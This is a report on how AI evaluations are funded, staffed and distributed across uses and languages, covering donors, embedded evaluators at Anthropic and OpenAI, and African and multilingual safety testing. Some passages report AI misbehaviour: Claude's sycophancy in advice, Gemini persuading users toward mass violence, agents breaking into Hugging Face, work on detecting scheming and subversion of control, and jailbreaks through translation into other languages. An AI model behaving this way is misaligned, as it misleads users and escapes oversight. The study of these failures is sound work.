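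Prandi and colleagues combined the 22 items into broader risks and found that 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation. Nearly all of these were about hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concerned a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Manipulation is therefore the best-covered risk if questions about hallucination and bias count as tests of it, and one of the worst-covered if they don't.

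### Why the three yardsticks disagree

| Use | Compared with US jobs | Compared with chatbot use | Compared with the EU list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Far more tests than its share of jobs | Closer to proportion, especially on Claude | Relevant mainly to hacking and automated AI research |
| Management | Few tests of agents | Few, but the gap is smaller | No separate item |
| Health questions from the public | Absent, because asking is not paid work | A common use that few general benchmarks target | Counted only indirectly, as false or unreliable answers |
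| Legal help | Very few tests of agents | Hard to judge, because OpenAI had no legal topic | Counted only indirectly, as for health |
| Help with weapons | Largely absent | Probably too rare to stand out | Almost absent from popular benchmarks |

The lists differ because they serve different purposes. Statisticians classify occupations to describe the economy, so a job with many workers counts for a lot even if AI isn't used in it yet. Companies classify chats to understand their customers, so common harmless requests count for more than rare dangerous ones. The EU code focuses on severe threats to society, and a wrong answer about one person's tuberculosis treatment doesn't qualify unless such errors happen on a very large scale.

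Each yardstick helps estimate part of the expected harm. Chat logs help estimate the number of exposures, and the EU's list reflects a judgement about severity. Employment gives a rough idea of how many people an agent could affect if companies adopted it throughout a field. None of them measures the chance of harm. Knowing that millions of people ask about medicines, for example, doesn't show how often the answers are wrong or how often people act on them.

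Anthropic's study of personal guidance shows how considering failure rates as well as use can change priorities. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Health would have ranked first by use alone and spirituality by failure rate alone, but Anthropic chose to work on relationships, which had the most sycophantic conversations in total. Relationships made up only 12% of guidance conversations but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones.

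Even this ranking leaves out severity. Flattering someone about a text message to a friend usually does less damage than agreeing that he should stop his medication. Severity also depends on who is asking. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not afford or reach a professional. A user without a doctor may follow a bad answer that a user with one might catch at the next appointment. Anthropic also found many high-stakes questions on subjects such as immigration, infant care, drug doses and credit card debt. It plans to build evaluations for these subjects, with particular attention to people who have nobody else to ask.

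## Funding records: who pays for evaluations

Anthropic will presumably pay for its planned evaluations of its own models' advice on immigration, infant care and debt. Developers also run most of the evaluations in their system cards themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, maps each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards. Their money comes from a small set of charities, companies and governments, sometimes including the developers they help to evaluate.

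Outside evaluators test for catastrophic risk largely because donors who worry about catastrophe pay them to, which helps explain why it gets more testing than the economic theory predicts. Donations can't explain the internal 68%, which developers pay for themselves.

### From a system card to a donor

The card names the organisation that ran an evaluation, and that organisation's list of donors, or a funder's list of grants, shows where its money comes from. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra names Apollo Research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated survey of donors, lists Apollo among the grantees of Global Technology Risk, a Berlin foundation. However, the grant may have paid for something other than Apollo's three days with Astra.

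The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of money or effort. The rest are outside evaluations, about 166 in total or roughly two per card. The count includes only tests that developers cited. Mount Sinai's study of ChatGPT Health came out after the product's launch, so it would be missing unless a later card mentioned it. The figure shows fairly well how much developers rely on outsiders when they release a model, but it is a poor measure of how much outside testing exists.

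The same names recur partly because there were few organisations to choose from. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described the field as a few specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and a few government agencies.

### Testing concentration against chance

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found the funding significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. As a hypothetical example of such a comparison, suppose ten funders make 30 grants between them, and one makes 12. If each grant were assigned to a funder at random, the average would be three per funder, and some funder would reach 12 in fewer than one in 5,000 trials, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

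By Manifund's figures, the largest donor in AI safety gave about 340 times as much in 2025 as the smallest with a recorded total. Almost any field with donors of such different sizes would fail a test against equal chances. Coverage depends more on whether the funders want to test the same things. One large donor with wide interests could pay for tests of many uses, while ten small donors with the same worry would all leave the same gaps.

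### What the records hide

The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, and public lists omit a lot of money. According to Manifund, the grants database of the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 and another of more than $70 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants in June but had not published a list of them by November. For a third donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund can itemise only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

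Missing records could make funding look more concentrated than it is, if many small donors go unrecorded, or less concentrated, if one donor gives through several charities. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives through three channels that would look like separate funders on a map that listed only charities. He is one of the two main donors to Coefficient Giving, provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and is a donor to Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme for joint grants.

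Non-cash support is also easy to miss. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to bill for model use. An evaluator that truthfully reports taking no payment from a company may still depend on that company's help to do its work.

### The main donors and what they want to fund

The table gives Manifund's figures as of November 2026. They are estimates for all AI safety work, including research, training and policy as well as evaluation. Some money appears twice because donors give to each other.

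| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated aims in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Preventing catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advising major donors, plus its own fund for frontier AI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
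| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Safety work in Asia and Europe, international cooperation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly threats to humanity's survival |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Joint grant rounds for several donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research on trustworthy AI |
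| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly individuals and new projects |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the amount expected for 2026. The 2026 share is uncertain because Coefficient's $1 billion is allocated to catastrophic risks in general, which may include some work unrelated to AI, and Longview's $200 million is a target from hiring materials that it has since taken down.

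None of the funders lists testing medical, legal or financial advice as an aim. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in young people comes closest to an everyday use. Coefficient's call for new organisations, Project Tailwind, offers $200,000 to more than $200 million but automatically screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal to test tuberculosis advice in Hausa would probably fail at that stage.

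Older grants had a similar focus. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals for benchmarks of what AI agents can do, out of concern about harms that could threaten billions of lives. The British and American government institutes later used several of the resulting tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. These included LAB-Bench for biology research, Cybench for hacking, and METR's tasks for autonomous agents. The grants probably did a lot to make dangerous capabilities measurable by giving governments ready-made tests, but nobody funded similar tests for benefits advice.

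The AI companies' joint fund has been much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund announced its latest grants in December 2025 and seems to be winding down. Longterm Wiki lists what appear to be the fund's projects, including automated testing for biosecurity risks, a benchmark for attacks on industrial control systems, and monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

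METR alone has since raised far more than that. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months to study autonomous capabilities, AI that speeds up AI research, monitoring systems and incidents.

### Three small grants for evaluation

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of what individual grants bought. The charity's fund for global catastrophic risks made five grants worth about $1.16 million, and three of them, worth $763,000, were for evaluation:

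- FAR.AI, a safety research group, received $500,000 to develop tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.
- Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same subject, also for the AI Office.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard that presents evaluation results in a common format, so that people can compare them across models and laboratories.

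The first grant followed a FAR.AI test, which found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when someone asked for the same thing directly. By Founders Pledge's account, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has an interest in presenting this result favorably, but a change that large after a known disclosure is better evidence that a test mattered than exists for most evaluations.

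The dashboard is the only one of the three that could help with every kind of use, and it received the least money. But it can only present existing results, so a neglected use would appear as a blank.

### Public institutes and private money

Government institutes could in principle correct for donors' preferences, because they answer to the public. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release with developers' voluntary cooperation. The EU AI Office has had binding enforcement powers since August 2026. Founders Pledge describes all three as small teams that have to subcontract or rely on outside experts for their basic work.

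Some of those experts depend on donations. FAR.AI and Apart Research are working for the AI Office with money from Founders Pledge, and METR gives the Office technical assistance. When a donor pays for manipulation tests, the regulator can therefore enforce its rules on manipulation more easily than its rules on a risk for which nobody has funded tests. Donors may influence which parts of the regulator's agenda get done first, but they do not set that agenda, because the topics must still fall within its mandate.

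Companies also support public research. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers of UK AISI's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of agents. Both commitments support general research, not the testing of particular models. Because of such commitments, a map with separate boxes for philanthropic, corporate and government money makes the three look more independent than they are.

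### Who would pay to test everyday uses

A survey of AI safety donors would not capture all the money spent on testing AI in health, education, legal aid or public services. A hospital may try out a diagnostic tool using its own budget, and a university may use a medical research grant. Neither would count as AI safety funding. The donors' lists show that AI safety funding, which has grown very fast, mostly goes elsewhere, but other funders may still pay for these tests.

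Some of the largest tests of medical use, such as HealthBench and the Nairobi trial, come from companies with a product to improve or sell. This fits the theory that testing follows commercial demand. It also suggests that the everyday uses least likely to be tested are those with neither a paying customer nor a risk of catastrophe, such as a tenant asking a free chatbot about an eviction notice. Legal aid charities have a reason to care about the answer, but they would have to pay for a test with money meant for clients.

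Whether donors are wrong to neglect these uses depends on expected harm. A donor who thinks AI could kill millions of people may reasonably judge that slightly reducing that risk matters more than preventing many wrong answers about rent. The case for specialising is also stronger if others pay for ordinary tests. It weakens as funding grows, because we probably learn less from the thousandth test for hacking than from the first test of advice on benefits. A donor with $1 billion a year could pay for many small tests without noticeably reducing its main work. One percent of that sum would pay for about 159 projects, each costing as much as the EvalEval grant.

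### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the leading developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. They did so after OpenAI disclosed how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access".

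Anthropic first chose Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Spread evenly, the combined minimum is $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving's recorded grants for all AI safety in 2025. These are expectations, not signed budgets, and "capacity" could include a lot besides tests. If the money arrives, companies may soon fund more outside evaluation of frontier models than charities do.

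Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company accepts that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet. Accenture is also a major customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. It therefore has some reason to look hard for faults that could disrupt its own work and that of its clients, but less reason to publish them.

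On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, that evaluators have no other significant business with those companies, and that no payment depend on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published four weeks later, has a similar rule that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so whether it meets this rule depends on what counts as dependence.

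#### METR at Anthropic

METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

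METR took no fee, but it did not control what it could publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, describe what was missing, and tell readers which conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know how much they must take on trust, which is not clear from most system cards, but they cannot check the estimate.

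#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

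Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce has agreed to report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

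Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

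Critics say OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

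Better access alone would not widen the range of subjects evaluated. The assessments at both companies deal mostly with alignment, safeguards, monitoring and the speed of AI research, which outside specialists already tested more than most other subjects. Accenture may bring some knowledge of how businesses use AI. None of the announced projects covers advice to the public on health, law or money. Embedded staff would be well placed to evaluate this advice, since they could ask to study private conversations and complaints that outsiders never see.

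### Donors with a stake in the result

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on their shareholders. Bak-Coleman makes this charge in two essays. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members are tied to the industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the two. One of his examples is Page Hedley, head of the evaluator Guidelight and a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also objects to the members' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked evaluators on the same grounds.

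The second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a rich man who invests in an AI company and whose charity also funds the organisation that evaluates it. The evaluator could follow a rule against taking company money and still be funded by someone who would lose money from a bad result.

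Organizations handle financial ties to AI companies in different ways. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, by default donate their shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they gain nothing financially from the policies they fund. This removes one motive, but a default allows exceptions, and it does not by itself determine what individual donors may own. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, is less strict. In *Support Us*, it says it holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio and promises to disclose sponsorship and data agreements with industry.

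The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest of any large donor, because much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. It is free to fund severe critics of the company, but outsiders can't check whether it does until it publishes its list of grants.

It is harder to tell whether such ties change results. Bak-Coleman shows that they exist and that the rules permit them, which is a good reason for fuller disclosure, but he does not compare the findings of evaluators with and without them. METR's report on Anthropic counts somewhat against the simple view that evaluators serve the companies they assess, since NPR says it prompted both concern in the field and calls for new regulation. But evaluators funded by people who fear runaway AI might be expected to publish alarming results about it. Their donors may influence which tests they run more than how they grade them.

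Companies can also exert pressure without paying anyone. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 cannot address, and a ban on shares or fees would not address it either.

Simulation has not settled how much this matters. In their model of the AI market, Dave and colleagues made the evaluator a business that charges the developers it tests. When the participants followed simple rules, the market became slightly more concentrated, though the change could easily be due to chance. When language models played the participants, the market became less concentrated, but there were only two such runs.

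### Paying without choosing the evaluator

Several proposals would separate payment for evaluations from control over them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in an assessment fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives a more detailed design, in which a separately governed administrator would collect the money and pay evaluators when they reach agreed milestones. The administrator would not see the findings, because knowing them might threaten its impartiality.

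Either design would make it harder for a company to punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. The AI Safety Fund's history is limited evidence that such an arrangement can be hard to maintain. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, first administered the fund, but Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own association has managed the fund since.

Even if a pooled fund were independent of companies, someone would also need to decide what it tests. If specialists already in the field made that choice, the fund could pay for excellent independent tests of hacking and bioweapons and still neglect uses such as advising a tenant who has received an eviction notice. A simple safeguard would be to reserve part of the money for testing uses that no company or major donor already supports. The administrator could identify candidates from usage data and complaints,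 and pay for small tests before committing to large ones.

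## Where evaluators live and which languages they test

Money reserved for neglected uses helps only if someone can test them, and that often takes local knowledge. In February 2025, the government institutes in NAAIMES jointly tested two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a copyright question about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that was no longer valid in Canada. The Canadian evaluator who marked the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

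Knowing the language matters too. One Swahili answer in the same exercise began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the language model grading the answers recorded that it was not a refusal. A translated test can also keep its foreign setting. A question in Telugu, a language of southern India, asked whether somebody living in Yokohama, Japan, was another person's biological parent. The model's reply was garbled, partly in English, and moved on to the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon.

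Translated tests also miss harms that the original test writers had not heard of. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies of safety in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets. They conclude that translated English benchmarks miss harms rooted in local culture. In one of the studies, a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people, and a translated American test is unlikely to mention those products.

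### Who writes the benchmarks

*InclusionMed* (2026) catalogued 388 medical benchmarks released between May 2023 and September 2026. American institutions released 37% of them and Chinese institutions 32%, which leaves about 120 from the rest of the world. The paper assigns each benchmark to the country of its first-listed institution, so the count can miss partners in other countries.

English appears in 88% of the benchmarks. Chinese institutions released about 124 of the benchmarks, but only about 69 from any country include Chinese. So at least about 55 benchmarks from China leave out Chinese, perhaps because their makers wanted an international audience.

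Authorship of multilingual benchmarks seems less concentrated. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that China, India, Germany, Britain and the United States together accounted for at least 40% of the benchmarks developed between 2021 and 2024.

A multilingual benchmark may contain little local material. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each language version of a dataset separately, they found that 56% were translated from English and 36% were originally created in the language.

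The ten languages with the most resources typically have tests for 14 kinds of task. The 160 with the fewest usually have tests for one to three, often translation or sorting texts by topic or sentiment. Safety tests are scarce across all 219 languages, with only about 25 language versions in total, nearly all in better-resourced languages.

Many of the 219 languages appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check the results for them against another. The exact number is unclear because the study gives it as both 48 languages and 36% of the total, but 48 is only 22% of 219.

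### India's share of use and of medical tests

Testing lags far behind use in India. The country accounted for 7.2% of Claude use in Anthropic's Economic Index for September 2025, second only to the United States at 21.6%.

For the other half of the comparison, *InclusionMed* selected five medical benchmarks and labelled each of their 1,034 tasks by country, where it could tell. It could do so for 338 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. Twelve other places share the remaining 20, so India can have at most nine, or 2.7%. Its coverage ratio is therefore no higher than:

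2.7% ÷ 7.2% = 0.37

The American ratio is 94.1% ÷ 21.6%, or about 4.4, which is more than eleven times India's.

This comparison is rough. The usage figure is more than a year old, covers one company's product and includes every subject, not just health. Most of the tasks have no identifiable country, and many of those may be equally useful in Delhi and Boston, since the symptoms of a heart attack are much the same in both. The gap matters more where care depends on local rules. One of the five benchmarks consists of 75 cases about administering American health care, such as getting an insurer's approval for treatment, and a good score on it is weak evidence that a model understands Indian hospitals.

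The language gap is even wider. Of the 1,034 tasks, 964 are in English, 29 in Portuguese, 21 in Estonian and 12 in Spanish. The other eight are spread across five languages, including Hindi, which has at most four tasks even though it has hundreds of millions of speakers and Estonian has about a million. However, many Indians write to chatbots in English, so India's share of use overstates the demand for tests in Indian languages. They still need answers that fit Indian drug brands and clinics.

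Uppadhyay and colleagues list Hindi among the languages with the most datasets, along with Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic. But a language can have many reading tests and still have hardly any that check whether a model gives safe medical advice.

### How much failure rates differ

In the ten-language exercise, human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues report that the result in every language was within roughly 10–15% of the English result, so the model mattered about as much as the language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm.

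On privacy questions, both models were less safe in English than in their safest other language, one by about 8% and the other by about 14%.

The differences were larger for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. At least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. When the Korean and English answers differed in substance, the attack had worked only in Korean 98 times and only in English 29 times. Japan and South Korea are rich countries with their own institutes and large amounts of digital text, so rich countries can have weak protection too.

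Older tests found much bigger gaps. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. That model is long out of date, and results from deliberate attacks are a poor guide to how a model answers a patient's honest question.

The two models tested in the joint exercise, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are also old. The published results come from one run per language, and most languages had few human evaluators.

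A scale from safe to harmful misses some failures. An answer in the wrong language can pass a safety test and still be useless to the person who asked. One model answered the Cantonese questions entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time.

Models' ordinary abilities also vary by language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on seven kinds of task in English and 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. Gemma 3, a smaller model with public weights, averaged 79.5 and 52.6, a gap about twice as large, which fits the Hausa study of drug advice. People who can't afford the best models, or who need one that works offline, may need local tests most.

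A fix made in one language may not carry over to others. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) report in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* that after researchers edited a model to correct a fact in English, the model often still got the fact wrong in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. Developers who fix a fault found in English should therefore repeat the test in other languages.

Automated judges make repeated testing cheaper, but their accuracy depends on the language. In the ten-language exercise, the judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu answers, but on no more than 5% of Swahili answers. In a later exercise, which tested agents and used different judges, Swahili was among the three languages with the most disagreement. A judge that works for chat in one language therefore needs to be checked again before it is used for agents.

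### Designing a test and running it

Even evaluators who know the language and the law may not be able to run their own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes design authority, which is control over what a test measures and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. An evaluator with only design authority may write a good test and still have to ask someone else to run it.

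The study applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Each team's independence rating depended on whether the team could choose what to test, run and repeat the test, and publish the results without anyone's permission.

| Projects | Who designed the test | Who controlled the resources | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | African teams | African teams | High |
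| Lelapa AI | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | African teams | Outsiders | Partial |
| Kenya in the 2025 agent exercise | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Kenya in the ten-language exercise | Outsiders | Outsiders | None documented |
| Studies of ultrasound and herbal medicine | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Two reviews that ran no models | African-led teams | No computing needed | Only over their own analysis |

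Teams with only design authority were at most partly independent. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The twelve projects are also those with good public documentation, so they may not be typical. The table is more useful for showing where particular teams depended on others.

#### Kenya's part in the joint exercises

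NAAIMES has published three joint exercises. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. It included results for Swahili and Yoruba, but its report documents no African role in analysing them.

In the ten-language exercise, Kenya's institute marked and analysed the Swahili answers. Singapore ran all the main tests on its own platform, wrote the marking instructions and led the overall analysis.

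Kenya had a larger role in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 158 tasks, including 79 on fraud. It lists ten fraud tasks that Kenya wrote, covering dangers such as phishing and impersonation. Most of the other tasks came from existing public datasets.

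Singapore ran Kenya's tasks too, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. France, South Korea and Australia also helped design the third exercise without leading it, and all three ran their own tests.

Poverty can't fully explain this division of labour, because *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record of Canada running a model either. Canada translated and marked the Farsi and Cantonese tests, much as Kenya did for Swahili. The reports don't show whether either country wanted to run models. Specialising may have suited both, and the reports may omit some of the institutes' work.

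The arrangement still has a drawback for Kenya. No public document gives Kenya the right to repeat the test on Singapore's platform, so if a new model comes out and Kenya wants to know whether it will help with the same frauds, Kenya would need another way to run the test.

#### What the computing costs

Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need, according to a 2024 United Nations estimate. But some projects needed very little computing power. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of processor time for a study of speech recognition. The SAfriSenti team, at South African universities, had no dedicated funding and used volunteers, university computers and some paid cloud services to label over 115,000 tweets in five languages.

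In the ultrasound study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona did all the analysis on one consumer-grade graphics card. The hospitals could probably have bought the card, but the researchers say the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the study.

Keeping up funding and access to computing seems to be a bigger problem than paying for one test. IrokoBench, which covers 17 African languages, relied on five separate short-term sources of money and computing. Uhura, a benchmark of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, used free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's own models. None of the access programmes the African projects used renews automatically, so a team may have to apply again each time it wants to test new models.

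### Which African languages are ready for safety tests

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, too many for anyone to write safety benchmarks for all of them soon. The readiness report by Azime and colleagues suggests where to begin. They ranked 58 languages by how much text is on the web, how well models translate into them, how many people speak them, and whether a country where they are spoken has a national AI policy. They call 15 "fully ready", including Hausa, Swahili, Zulu and Amharic, 10 "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging". All other African languages need basic support first.

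"Fully ready" means that researchers could build a good safety benchmark in the language now, not that models are safe in it. Five small models gave poor and sometimes harmful drug advice in Hausa, one of the 15 fully ready languages.

The ranking is a sensible guide to what is feasible, but it only partly reflects need. It favours languages that models already translate well, where they probably make fewer mistakes. Across the 14 African languages with test scores, GPT-4o tended to perform better in languages with more web text, with rank correlations of 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation (1 would be a perfect match). A funder that strictly followed the ranking would leave the languages with the weakest models until last. However, a mistake in a widely spoken language can reach more people, which is a reason to evaluate those languages earlier.

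Few safety benchmarks exist even for the languages at the top. Lemofouet and colleagues name three for Africa:

- LSR tests whether models still refuse harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala.
- UbuntuGuard is the first African safety benchmark based on written policies.
- Uhura tests truthfulness more than safety, and its questions are translations of English ones.

The review names more for South and Southeast Asia. It covers only studies in English from three large databases, so it could have missed work that African universities published locally.

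### Evaluators, customers or data

Languages with few tests usually also have few evaluators, few paying customers and little digital text, so counting tests by language can't show which of these shortages matters most. A few unusual cases help to separate them.

The five medical benchmarks have more tasks in Estonian than in Spanish. Commercial value can't explain this, because Estonian is a tiny market, though it has plenty of digital text for its size. The most likely reason is that some of the clinicians who contributed questions happened to work in Estonian, but 21 tasks are too few to support a general rule.

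The joint exercises included Farsi and Cantonese, although neither Iran nor Hong Kong has an institute in the network. Canada's institute could provide fluent speakers. Evaluators who know a language can test it from abroad, so emigrants can fill some gaps. However, the Canadian evaluator judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, which would be the wrong standard for a user in Hong Kong.

Uppadhyay and colleagues found that Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of tests written from scratch, even though text in its languages is scarce, while Europe and East Asia rely most on translation. Scarce text therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to writing original tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues credit African research projects such as AfroBench, which suggests that organised local researchers can overcome a shortage of data. But translation software is also worse for many African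 languages, so researchers there may write their own questions because translating is not a good option. Most of these datasets test ordinary language skills, and safety tests may face different obstacles.

The quality of data may matter more than its amount. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), which compares datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, suggests that poor translation and labelling may be why safety training is weaker in some languages. If so, funding skilled translators, who are in a sense local evaluators, would help more than funding more text.

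Chinese is the clearest evidence that a language can be left out of benchmarks even when many evaluators live where it is spoken. China has many evaluators, a huge market and abundant text, yet dozens of its medical benchmarks leave out Chinese. Academic rewards for publishing in English could explain this, and they would affect researchers in Nairobi too.

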